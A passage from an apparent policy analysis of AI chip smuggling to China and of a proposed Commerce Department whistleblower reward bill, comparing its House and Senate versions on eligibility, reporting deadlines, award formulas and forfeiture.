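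Trade statistics can also point to smuggling. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian customs data for 2024 and 2025. China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. A smuggler has reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, which would produce such a gap. However, countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently, and the totals do not show which servers contained restricted chips.

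C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and counted only chips the documents explicitly mentioned. It considers its total almost certainly too low. Several kinds of evidence point to large-scale smuggling, so it is hard to believe that the true figure is only a few thousand chips, but the evidence does not narrow it down much further. None of the estimates covers 2026. The CNAS figure is for 2024 alone, and those by ChinaTalk and Epoch stop at the end of 2025. Smuggling may have fallen since then, because Chinese companies could buy some H200s legally and US authorities had disrupted several large networks.

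### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia used to say that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang has now abandoned that claim, though he told senators that Nvidia itself had followed the rules. He did not say how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the most important question the hearings left open.

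Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are not very useful. A spokesperson told The Wire China early in 2026 that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centres are large, complicated systems and Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. The company says China's military has plenty of domestic chips.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, partly agrees. He thinks schemes like the Texas one are unlikely to supply the hundred thousand or more chips that a leading AI developer needs in one place. But he notes that research institutes and military users often run simulations on much smaller systems, which could need only a few thousand chips. The Super Micro allegations also weaken Nvidia's argument, because they concern hundreds of complete servers, which a Chinese data centre would not have to assemble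 from parts.

The CNAS report also cites evidence that Nvidia chips matter to China. Of 22 notable AI models developed only in China by 2025, just two were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese developers therefore relied on foreign chips, but not necessarily smuggled ones, since Nvidia was legally selling weaker chips to China for much of that time.

### What tips can detect that other methods miss

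Company checks are the earliest chance to stop a diversion because they can take place before any hardware leaves the seller. Nvidia told CRN that the Georgia case proved its checks worked (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). They did work in that case, but the alleged smugglers had made elementary mistakes, such as copying in a man whose company was in China.

A buyer who lies convincingly can get past a seller's checks. Hsu's false story got past Lenovo, which says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its paperwork. Checks are even weaker if the seller's own managers are involved, as prosecutors allege of Liaw, a board member and senior vice president. A customer refused by one company may also get the chips from others. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire notes that Megaspeed kept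 receiving Nvidia chips from other companies.

Some proposals would therefore extend checks to the businesses between the chipmaker and the user. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for stronger verification of resellers and distributors, consistently enforced. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved logistics companies. Such checks would make it harder for smugglers to hide behind a middleman, but a certified distributor could still have a dishonest employee.

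Inspections can show whether hardware is where it should be on the day of the visit, but inspectors can be deceived, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say the team had seen non-working copies and that the real servers were already in China. They also allege that before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers and move them onto the copies, and that Sun then answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from a law firm.

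An inspector might have caught this by switching on a few servers or arriving without warning. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that that bill would accept "periodic" audits as a security measure without requiring them to be random. Operators who know the date can move things beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. But even a surprise visit covers only one site, and the chips can leave the next day.

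Location verification would check far more chips, far more often. In the most discussed version, a chip sends a signed reply to a computer at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia but cannot pass a check from a nearby computer warrants further investigation. CNAS recommends adding location verification through software and argues that it would also help BIS trace which exporter sold a missing chip.

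A chip that stops responding to location checks might be in China, or it might be broken or offline, and someone still has to find out which. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, so a server in Malaysia that a prohibited Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every one. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have up to a year before it had to require any security mechanism on exported chips, and audits would be one of the options. Location checks may therefore have no effect on smuggling in 2027.

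A tip can reveal what people knew and intended, which an inspection or a location signal usually cannot. In March 2024, according to the Georgia complaint, Kelly drafted a message to possible business partners that mentioned customers in China, where distribution was banned. Zheng told him to remove the reference to China because it would attract US government attention. Kelly replied that other people had already heard much the same thing. If the account is true, several outsiders could have reported the plan while it was still a plan, and their messages would have been useful evidence.

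Tips can also reveal who is renting a chip, and they can cover old smuggling, including chips that nobody can now locate.

But a tip depends on somebody knowing enough, caring enough and being willing to take the risk. A warehouse worker who relabels boxes may not know that a licence is missing. The people who understand the whole scheme are often making money from it. In a draft message, Kelly promised "millions of dollars in profits per order". Other informants may be mistaken or may want to damage a rival. A location check does not have these problems, and it can cover thousands of chips without anyone volunteering.

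A tip is therefore of little use until BIS confirms it by other means. In New Jersey, an undercover agent did this two days after the information came in, while the chips were still in the warehouse. If the agency had waited a few weeks, the pallets would probably have been on their way to China.

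## How a tip would become an investigation

The bill sets firm deadlines only for the start of a case. BIS would have 60 days to judge a report, and an investigation could then take any "reasonable" time.

The House and Senate versions differ in ways that matter to someone reporting smuggling. The most recent House version is an amendment that Kean offered to the defence bill in June 2026. It changed parts of his original bill, H.R. 6322.

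### Who could report

The text that the U.S. Senate passed in May defines a whistleblower as any individual, or two or more acting jointly, who gives the Secretary information about a possible violation. Whistleblowers can be citizens of any country and need not work for the company involved, so a lorry driver in Penang or the smuggler's landlord would count. A company cannot be a whistleblower, so a server maker that discovered a rival's false paperwork would not qualify, but one of its employees could.

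The information has to reach the Secretary. Someone who tells only the FBI or a newspaper is not yet a whistleblower under this definition.

US federal employees doing their jobs do not count either, so a customs inspector who finds mislabelled servers at a port cannot claim a reward. The bill does not exclude foreign officials in this way, so a Malaysian customs officer could apparently qualify.

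The Senate-passed text also excludes individuals on three government lists: the Treasury's main sanctions list, the Entity List and the Denied Persons List, which names people BIS has barred from export transactions. The version introduced in the Senate excluded only people on the sanctions list. H.R. 6322 had all three lists, but Kean's June amendment dropped the Entity List.

That change would affect few people, because the exclusion applies only to individuals who are themselves on a list. An engineer at a Chinese company on the Entity List could still report under any of the versions. For listed individuals, Congress has to choose between getting information from people who may know a smuggling network well and refusing to pay anyone the government has called a threat.

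People who took part in the smuggling can also be whistleblowers, although whether they could collect an award is a separate question.

### What makes information original

Information has to pass four tests to count as original:

- It comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis.
- The Secretary does not know it from any other source.
- It does not come exclusively from an allegation in a legal hearing, a government report or investigation, or the news media, unless the whistleblower was the source of that allegation.
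- The whistleblower provides it voluntarily, without a request from the Secretary or any other government official.

Outsiders can meet the first test because it includes the word "analysis". Someone with no contact with smugglers could compare shipping records with company registers and notice that a property company is importing servers. The third test probably would not exclude such a tip, because shipping records are not allegations.

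The second test is the hardest for a whistleblower to judge, because only BIS knows what its files contain. The test seems to apply to each piece of information rather than to the whole case. If BIS already suspects a buyer but does not know where the servers are, a warehouse worker who supplies the address has told it something new. But BIS would decide what it already knew, and that decision could save the government from paying an award.

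The second test could also penalise people who speak to someone else first. Suppose an employee warns her manager about a false certificate, and the company confesses to BIS before she writes to the agency. BIS would then already have the information when her tip arrived. Both House texts make an exception where the whistleblower is the original source of what BIS knows, but the Senate-passed text does not.

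Under the Senate version, an employee who tipped off a journalist would pass the third test, which protects the source of a news story, but she could fail the second if BIS read the story before she reported. The Senate wording rewards people for going straight to BIS, which may get it the information sooner but gives employees less reason to let their company fix the problem first.

The fourth test is also strict. If an FBI agent asks a warehouse worker what is in the boxes, the worker's answer is not original information, even if it is useful.

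### Sending a report

BIS would have to provide a secure reporting website within 120 days of the bill becoming law. It already accepts tips through an online form and a hotline. The Senate-passed text lets it upgrade an existing portal, while the introduced text appeared to require a new one.

The portal would accept reports about items as well as people, whereas the introduced text mentioned only violators. Under the newer wording, a dock worker could report a suspicious pallet without knowing who was responsible for it.

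Kean's amendment keeps the 120-day deadline for the portal but allows 180 days to set up the reward programme. That would give BIS longer to work out its procedures, but people could be sending in reports for up to two months before the programme existed.

Anyone could also report anonymously instead of using the portal, with or without a lawyer. The bill leaves the method to BIS. A lawyer would be useful because BIS could send questions and updates through the lawyer without learning the client's name, whereas investigators would have nobody to ask about an unsigned letter. BIS could require a name before paying an award, and under the Senate-passed text it could pay only for information that the whistleblower had submitted under penalty of perjury.

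### The 60-day decision and what follows

The 60-day deadline covers every whistleblower's report. BIS has to read and judge a report even if its information turns out not to be original, but it can pay only for original information.

No version of the bill defines "credible" or "formal investigation". Kean's amendment would let the Secretary issue rules for the programme, and BIS could use those rules to define both. BIS would have to investigate every report it found credible, so a credible report of a minor paperwork error would require a formal investigation just as one of 2,000 missing servers would. If BIS were overloaded, it would be tempted to interpret "credible" narrowly, because it could turn a report away only by finding it not credible.

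The versions differ more on what happens next:

| | Introduced Senate text | Senate-passed text | H.R. 6322 as introduced | Kean's June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme starts within | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| Credibility decision within | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Investigation ends within | 180 days, unless "particularly complex" | a reasonable time | a reasonable time | a reasonable time |
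| First update by | day 30 | day 90 | day 60 | day 60 |
| Later updates at least every | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days |

The 180-day limit would have given whistleblowers and Congress a deadline to hold BIS to, but it is poorly suited to chip smuggling. In the Georgia case, prosecutors brought charges almost two years after the last suspicious order. A fixed limit could push investigators to drop difficult cases, or to label most of them "particularly complex", which would make the limit meaningless. The Senate-passed text requires BIS to act "with urgency", which is more realistic but provides no way to tell when BIS is late.

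Frequent updates take up staff time. If BIS had 500 open reports, it would have to send about 6,000 updates a year under the introduced Senate text, 2,000 under the Senate-passed text and 1,000 under the House versions. But a whistleblower who hears nothing for six months may assume BIS has dropped the matter. She may then stop collecting evidence or go to a journalist, and BIS could lose a source who still works at the company.

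She might not learn much from the updates anyway. All versions let BIS leave out information that could compromise an investigation, and under the Senate-passed text BIS also doesn't have to confirm that an investigation exists. BIS could therefore send her an update that only confirms it received her report.

BIS could also ban a person from reporting after "multiple" reports that it had found not credible, which might mean as few as two. The ban would not require bad faith and would have no set end date or right of appeal, so it could stop an honest person from submitting a correct report after two mistaken ones. It would also be easy to get around, because BIS could not tell whether an anonymous report came from someone it had banned.

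BIS faces no penalty for missing a deadline. ECRA exempts the agency's work from much of the law that people normally use to sue federal agencies, so a whistleblower whose report sat unread for a year would probably have no remedy in court. No version of the bill requires BIS to publish how many reports it receives or how many it assesses on time.

### A tip from a server reseller

Suppose the Senate-passed text became law on 1 January 2027. BIS would have to open the portal and start the programme by 1 May.

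**Day 0, 3 May.** An employee of a server reseller in Malaysia is handling an order for 64 servers, each with eight H200 chips. The buyer is a four-month-old company with no website. A firm in Hong Kong has paid the deposit, and the buyer wants the servers delivered to a freight warehouse on 14 June. Through a lawyer, the employee anonymously sends BIS the order, the payment record and the warehouse address.

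She does not need to prove that the servers are going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia under its November rule, so it can check its records to see whether anyone obtained one for this order and which user the licence named.

**On day 42, 14 June,** the servers arrive at the warehouse. BIS still has 18 days to decide whether the report is credible, so it could miss the shipment and still meet its deadline. When goods are about to move, BIS needs to respond within about two days, as it did in the New Jersey case, but the bill has no faster track for such reports.

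**By day 60, 2 July,** BIS must judge the report and, if it is credible, open a formal investigation. The documents and the delivery date should make that decision easy.

**Day 90, 1 August.** The lawyer must receive an update by this date, though it may reveal nothing about the investigation. The next is due within another 90 days. Kean's amendment would have required the first update by 2 July, but the second could have come as late as 29 December. The introduced Senate text would have required the first update by 2 June, and an investigation opened on 2 July would normally have had to end by 29 December.

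Suppose the server manufacturer had warned BIS about the same order in April. BIS would still have to assess the employee's report by 2 July, but the order would no longer count as original information. The Hong Kong payment might still count if the manufacturer had not known about it. The employee could not find out whether any of her information was original, because BIS would not tell her what was already in its files.

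If she had only forwarded a newspaper article about the buyer, she would have no original information. But if the article had prompted her to search her company's records and she had found the payment, her report would not rest exclusively on the news, and she could still qualify.

### Whether BIS could keep up

BIS could probably judge most reports within 60 days if it assigned enough people. If it received 1,000 reports a year, for example, and each took two working days to check, it would need about nine people working full-time. But if one report in ten were credible, BIS would also have to open 100 formal investigations a year, each of which could take months and require work abroad.

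BIS is a small agency for that workload. Around 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees, many of whom dealt with licences, and about a dozen export control officers abroad, who check on foreign buyers. One officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia. In the Malaysian example, a visit to the warehouse might have depended on that officer's availability and on the Malaysian government's cooperation. These staffing numbers may have changed since.

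BIS's budget was about $171 million in fiscal 2025, judging by the increase it requested for the following year. Members of both parties have objected to proposals to cut it, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

Amendment 5445, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, requires BIS to cover the reward programme's start-up costs from its existing budget until the new Fund receives its first fines. BIS must also have a plan for publicising the programme by the time the portal opens. Reports could therefore arrive a year or more before any fines help pay to handle them.

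The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved related bills in April, including H.R. 4505, which calls for more export control officers abroad and passed by 41 votes to 3. That bill would probably help more with chip cases than the others, because so many of the suspicious buyers are in Southeast Asia.

More staff would not solve the problem if senior officials blocked cases, as some former employees allege. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported claims by former officials that the department, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that investigators had turned to the FBI because cases "died inside Commerce".

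Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025, according to the CBS report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The claims come from insiders, at least some of them former officials, and nobody has tested them in court or in a published official inquiry. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

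If the allegations are even partly true, they expose a weakness in the bill, which lets the Secretary decide whether a report is credible. A Secretary who wanted to protect a company could reject a report about it, and the whistleblower could not appeal. The bill would still make interference somewhat harder. BIS can now leave a tip undecided, but under the bill it would have to decide by a set date. A whistleblower with good documents could then tell Congress that BIS had dismissed the report.

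Congress can check on BIS to some extent, because ECRA entitles the chairman and the senior minority member of the relevant committees to information that BIS has obtained under its export regulations. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this power in July, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She complained that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had not confirmed that the agency was enforcing its worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips.

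Her complaint also suggests that a good tip could fail if BIS has decided not to enforce the rule that was broken, because a reward programme cannot make it do so. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which remained in the regulations until November 2026 although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. During those 18 months, an employee at a chip factory could have reported a clear breach and seen nothing happen.

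BIS also seems to be taking enforcement more seriously. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. This does not contradict the CBS reports, which mostly concern 2025. But companies that get less guidance may make more honest mistakes, and their employees could report those too, adding minor cases to BIS's workload.

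### How long the government has to bring a case

The government generally has five years from the date of an export control violation to bring a civil or criminal case, even if nobody discovers the violation until much later. A tip in the fifth year may therefore be accurate and original but leave BIS too little time to build a case.

The first broad controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022, so the time limit for the earliest violations will start to run out in October 2027. In the example above, that would be only five months after the portal opened. The order in the Georgia case dates from October 2023, and a similar deal from that month that nobody has yet reported would be too old to pursue from October 2028.

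H.R. 8202 would extend the limit to ten years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April. Congress made the same change for most sanctions violations in 2024, so the government can now have twice as long to pursue someone for breaking sanctions on Iran as for smuggling chips to China.

A longer limit would suit a reward programme because people often report only after they have left a job or fallen out with a business partner. It would also give BIS time to trace shell companies through several countries. But exporters generally have to keep their records for only five years, so the documents behind an older tip may be gone unless BIS lengthens that period too. BIS might also feel less pressure to act quickly, and a fine in 2035 would not undo a Chinese data centre's use of the chips since 2027.

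Congress can extend the time limit for crimes that prosecutors can still charge, but the Constitution bars it from reviving a criminal case once the limit has expired. If the extension in H.R. 8202 became law before October 2027, it could keep open every criminal case under the 2022 chip rules. After that, the oldest cases would begin to expire.

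## How awards would be calculated and paid

An award would be a percentage of the fine the government collects from the violator. Its size would therefore depend on how large a fine BIS imposed and whether the violator could pay it.

### The maximum fines

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets out ECRA's criminal and civil penalties. A court can punish wilful violations of the export rules with fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a civil fine without going to court or showing that the violation was wilful, but it must first give the accused notice and the chance of a hearing.

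For AI chips, the civil maximum is usually much higher than the criminal one. It is a fixed sum per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. It has stayed there because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains. Twice the value exceeds the fixed sum for any transaction above about $187,000, which is less than the average price of a server in the Georgia case.

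H.R. 5853, a bill by Texas Republican Keith Self, would raise the fixed sum to $1.2 million and the multiple to four times the transaction's value. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 in April. Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim have proposed the same increase in S. 4883, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026). David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has argued that the current maximum is too low, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

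The higher limits in Self's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025), would apply only to violations that take place after it becomes law. If someone reported in 2027 that servers had left for China in 2025, the fine could still be no more than twice the servers' value.

### From the fine to the award

The text that the U.S. Senate passed has a simple formula:

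award = 10 to 30 percent × the amount of the fine collected

The Secretary would choose the percentage by considering how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The bill does not define or weight these factors, so BIS could pay 10 percent for an excellent tip. Kean's June amendment adds a fifth factor, anything else the Secretary considers relevant in a particular case. That would let BIS pay less to someone who had helped the smugglers, but it would also make awards harder to predict.

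The range seems to apply to the combined awards in a case, so three whistleblowers would share at most 30 percent. Under the Senate-passed text, people who report jointly would split the money equally, so a bookkeeper who traced the payments for months would get the same amount as a colleague who only helped her write the report. The House texts would let BIS decide the split.

Suppose a company illegally ships $100 million worth of servers to China. The maximum civil fine is $200 million. If BIS collects that full amount, the award would be between $20 million and $60 million. Under H.R. 5853, the maximum fine would be $400 million and the award could be as much as $120 million.

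If the seller is instead a shell company with $3 million in the bank, BIS can still impose a $200 million fine, but it can collect only $3 million, so the award is between $300,000 and $900,000. That is less than a sixtieth of what the whistleblower would get if BIS collected the full fine, even though the tip may have been just as good and the same servers are in China.

### What recent fines would have paid

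The largest recent BIS settlement with an established company shows how large awards could be. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a California company, agreed to pay about $252 million, which BIS (2026) called its second-highest penalty ever. The company had sent chipmaking machines called ion implanters to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, then to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, without the required licences. According to TrendForce, it made 56 such shipments in 2021 and 2022, worth about $126 million. Under the bill, an employee whose tip led to that penalty could have received between $25 million and $76 million.

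That case was unusual because BIS imposed the full statutory maximum. In most settlements it imposes less, often much less, because of mitigating factors, according to Mondaq's *Export enforcement update huge penalty imposed for semiconductor re exports to China*. The German company Bosch agreed to pay half the value of its sales to Huawei, Morales (2026) reports in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. In 2024 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 over $17.1 million in shipments, about 3 percent of their value, according to Supply Chain Dive.

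A fine can also lead to no award. In April 2026 BIS announced a $1.7 million penalty against a California manufacturer that had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) notes that BIS suspended the penalty. A company normally has to pay a suspended penalty only if it breaks the terms of its settlement, so there may never be any money to fund an award.

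The table applies the formula to these cases as if a whistleblower's tip had led to each fine and, unless otherwise shown, the company had paid it in full. The first two rows show the invented example.

| Case | Value of goods | Fine imposed | Fine collected | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: solvent seller | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million | $20–60 million |
| Invented: shell company | $100 million | $200 million | $3 million | $300,000–900,000 |
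| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | $252 million | $25–76 million |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | $36 million | $3.6–10.8 million |
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000–150,000 |
| California manufacturer | $400,000 | $1.7 million | nothing | nothing |

Fines may be larger in future. They have been rising this year, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), and since 2024 BIS's guidelines have tied them more closely to the value of the transaction.

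### Which violations the reward favours

The formula pays most for reports about large, established companies. These companies have money and want to keep exporting, so BIS can pressure them. Applied Materials, for example, will lose its right to export for three years if it breaks its settlement.

A shell company has little to lose, and its owners can abandon it and register another. An individual smuggler may have more money but rarely enough to pay a fine based on the value of the goods. If the allegations against the California company owner arrested in October over more than $300 million of servers are true, the civil maximum would be more than $600 million. BIS seems very unlikely to collect more than a small part of that.

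The reward is therefore weakest for the secret smuggling that the bill's title suggests. It is much stronger for violations like those of Applied Materials, where a well-known company shipped its own products and kept records of them. Those cases also matter, because chipmaking equipment helps China produce its own chips, but they are not the cases the bill's sponsors mostly talk about.

Even a small award could persuade some people to report. For a warehouse worker in Malaysia, $300,000 would be many years' wages. A salesman in California who expects to lose his career might want a lot more.

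Smuggling schemes also often involve a solvent company, such as a server maker or a freight forwarder. If an insider can show that this company knew about the diversion or ignored obvious warning signs, BIS may be able to impose a fine that the company can pay. That gives whistleblowers a reason to collect evidence against the companies best placed to stop smuggling. It also tempts them to exaggerate the guilt of a seller that was deceived, so BIS would need to check such claims carefully.

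### Who could not collect an award

Some people could report a violation but could not get paid for it. The Senate-passed text bars awards for information that someone obtained through one of these jobs:

- officer, director, trustee or partner of an entity that handles the violator's internal processes for dealing with legal violations
- employee of an entity that carries out compliance work or internal audits for the violator
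- employee of a public accounting firm, if the information came from certain work that federal securities laws require

The House texts have almost the same list, but for accountants they cover work that any federal law requires.

Companies pay compliance staff to find problems so that the companies can fix them. If a compliance officer could earn $20 million by reporting a violation to BIS, she might keep quiet inside the company and let it grow. But she may also be the only honest person who sees the whole transaction.

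The wording fits an outside consultant better than the violator's own compliance staff, because it refers to an employee of "an entity" that does compliance work "for" the violator. BIS would probably apply it to both, since the reason for the rule is the same. But it could not treat everyone at a company that audits itself as a compliance employee, because that would exclude most insiders from the programme.

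The bar also depends on who committed the violation. Suppose a compliance officer at a server maker discovers that a customer has lied about where its servers are going. She works for the server maker, not the customer that broke the rules, so she could apparently collect an award for reporting the customer. If the server maker had also broken the rules, she could not collect a share of its fine unless an exception applied. Awards for reporting customers are helpful in chip cases because the compliance staff of honest sellers are often the first to see a suspicious order.

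Nobody could collect an award for information obtained by breaking US federal or state criminal law, for example by hacking into a company's email. Breaking foreign law would not disqualify an informant. An engineer in Shenzhen who violated Chinese secrecy laws to copy a delivery list could still get an award, although he would be taking an enormous risk.

The bill is less clear about whether smugglers themselves, who can be whistleblowers under it, could get paid. BIS could argue that someone who learned about a conspiracy by joining it obtained the information through a crime, which would deny awards to the brokers and couriers who know the most. Or it could apply the rule only to crimes such as theft and hacking, in which case it might pay a smuggler out of his partner's fine.

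The SEC's programme avoids part of this problem by refusing awards to anyone convicted of a crime related to the case. No version of the chip bill has that rule. Under the Senate-passed text, BIS could decline to pay a ringleader, but the House texts make awards mandatory, so BIS might have to pay him at least 10 percent.

### The three exceptions and the perjury rule

A disqualified person could still collect an award in any of three situations.

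The first is that she reasonably believed reporting to BIS was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". This makes sense for securities fraud, where investors lose money, but the main harm from chip smuggling is to national security. An auditor who feared that chips were going to a Chinese military laboratory would have to argue that somebody would also lose money, perhaps her employer through a large fine.

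An auditor could also collect an award if she reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation. In a case like the alleged fake-server scheme at Super Micro's customer, she would have good grounds for that belief if she saw workers moving serial numbers before an inspection.

The last exception applies once 120 days have passed since she gave the information to her supervisor, the company's audit committee or its chief legal or compliance officer. If a compliance auditor had warned her supervisor about the invented Malaysian order on 3 May 2027, the 120 days would end on 31 August, 11 weeks after the servers reached the warehouse.

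The bill does not specify whether a whistleblower must wait the 120 days before reporting to BIS or only before being paid. If only the payment has to wait, she could warn her supervisor and BIS on the same day and lose nothing, because a case would take much longer than 120 days. But a cautious lawyer might advise her to wait before reporting, and someone else might tell BIS in the meantime. BIS could solve this by announcing that people may report immediately.

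As written, these exceptions also cover information that someone obtained through a crime. A person who stole documents could collect an award if he had shown them to his supervisor 120 days earlier. The senators probably did not intend this, since the exceptions seem designed for auditors and compliance staff.

The Senate-passed text also bars awards for information that the whistleblower did not submit under penalty of perjury. Someone who knowingly lied could be prosecuted, but an honest mistake would not be perjury. The rule should discourage people from inventing stories about a rival or a former employer, although US prosecutors would struggle to prosecute someone who lied from another country. Neither the text introduced in the Senate nor the House texts include this rule.

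A good informant may not know about the rule. A dock worker who sends BIS a photograph and two lines of text may forfeit a large award for not signing a declaration. BIS could put the declaration on its online form, and an anonymous whistleblower could sign one and leave it with a lawyer. But BIS would also have to decide whether someone who sent an unsworn tip could swear to it later.

### How the House and Senate terms differ

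H.R. 6322, as Kean and Johnson introduced it, and Kean's June amendment agree on every point in this table.

| | Senate-passed text | House texts |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a qualifying tip | BIS "may" pay | BIS "shall" pay |
| Minimum fine | none | more than $1 million |
| Violations before the bill becomes law | not mentioned | covered, if the report comes afterwards |
| Cases brought by other agencies | not covered | BIS may pay an award |
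| Perjury declaration | required | not required |
| Money kept in the Fund at year-end | estimated cost of outstanding awards | at least $100 million |

The most important difference is probably that the Senate-passed text says BIS "may" make an award, while the House texts say it "shall." Under the Senate-passed text, the 10 percent minimum applies only if BIS decides to make an award. BIS could use a tip to collect $200 million and pay the whistleblower nothing, and she probably could not challenge that decision in court. Under the House texts, BIS would owe her at least $20 million if she met the conditions.

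BIS would also have a financial reason to refuse awards. Once it has paid all outstanding awards, it could use money in the Fund for general enforcement, so each refusal could leave more for its own work. Officials might still choose to pay, since a reputation for not paying would discourage future tips. But someone deciding whether to risk her job cannot know what BIS will do, and a law saying that BIS "shall" pay would reassure her more than a promise from the agency. No version of the bill sets a deadline for payment.

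The House's $1 million threshold would save BIS from calculating many small awards, but it would also remove the reward for some useful tips. A tip that led to GlobalFoundries' $500,000 fine would earn nothing under the House texts but up to $150,000 under the Senate's. Because the threshold depends on the fine BIS imposes, a whistleblower who exposed a shell company could meet the threshold even if BIS collected only a few hundred thousand dollars.

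A fine of exactly $1 million would produce no award, while a slightly larger one would produce at least $100,000. People thinking of reporting may not know whether a fine will exceed that threshold. Since BIS negotiates most fines, a whistleblower could lose her award because the company's lawyers negotiated the fine down to $1 million or less.

The House texts clearly cover older violations, as long as the person reports them after the bill becomes law. The Senate-passed text doesn't mention older violations but probably covers them too, because it refers to fines for violations without limiting when they took place. However, its use of "may" would let BIS refuse to pay an award. The person who told agents about the New Jersey warehouse in May 2025 could get nothing under the House texts because the report came too early.

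The House texts also allow awards for "related actions", meaning cases that other US government bodies bring based on the same information. Under the Senate-passed text, a fine for smuggling under a law other than ECRA would not count towards an award. Prosecutors do not always rely on ECRA. Alan Hao Hsu, for example, pleaded guilty to smuggling as well as export violations.

The House texts give no method for calculating an award for a related action. Their award range of 10 to 30 percent applies only to the fine under ECRA, and BIS could choose to pay nothing for the related action. A related action also counts only if the information has led to a successful export control case. The provision on related actions would not have helped in the Applied Materials case, because the Justice Department and the SEC closed their investigations without taking action.

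Every version of the bill refers to a "fine", while BIS usually announces "civil penalties". The difference should not cause a problem, because ECRA lists a fine as one of the civil penalties that BIS can impose. Julie Johnson's separate proposal for a reward programme covering military exports, the House Rules Committee's *Defense Exports Control Whistleblower Incentive Program* (2026), avoids any doubt by using "civil penalty".

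### Whether forfeited property counts

In the Senate-passed text, the programme's purposes are to reward information that leads to fines and information that leads to forfeiture under section 1761(j) of ECRA, which deals with goods that BIS has seized. Forfeiture means that the government takes property connected with a violation, such as smuggled chips or the money someone paid for them.

The rest of the bill does not carry out the second purpose. BIS can pay an award only if the information led to a fine, and the amount depends only on how much of that fine it collects. If a tip let agents seize $50 million worth of chips but nobody paid a fine, there would be no award. If BIS also collected a $3 million fine, the award would be $300,000 to $900,000, the same as it would be without the seizure.

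BIS can use the Fund only for awards that follow the bill's award rules, and those rules require a fine. A whistleblower's lawyer could argue that BIS must also have the power to reward information leading to forfeiture, because the bill tells the Secretary to do so, but the award rules make that argument weak. The introduced Senate text did not mention forfeiture. The senators seem to have added it to the programme's purposes without changing the formula to match.

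The House texts count forfeiture only if it "results in net proceeds" to the Fund. But they allow only fines into the Fund, so that condition could be met only if another law sent forfeiture proceeds there.

This gap matters most in smuggling cases. Under ECRA, someone convicted of a criminal violation must give up the illegally exported goods, any property used in the crime and the proceeds. After that, a smuggler may have little left to pay a fine. If the government used forfeiture to take the $50 million or more that Hsu and his company received from China, that money would not count toward any award. If it did count, an award of 10 to 30 percent of $50 million would be $5 million to $15 million.

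Congress could fix this by adding the net proceeds of forfeiture to both the award formula and the list of deposits. If it changed only the formula, the Fund would have to pay awards for forfeited property without receiving the proceeds.

### How money would move through the Fund

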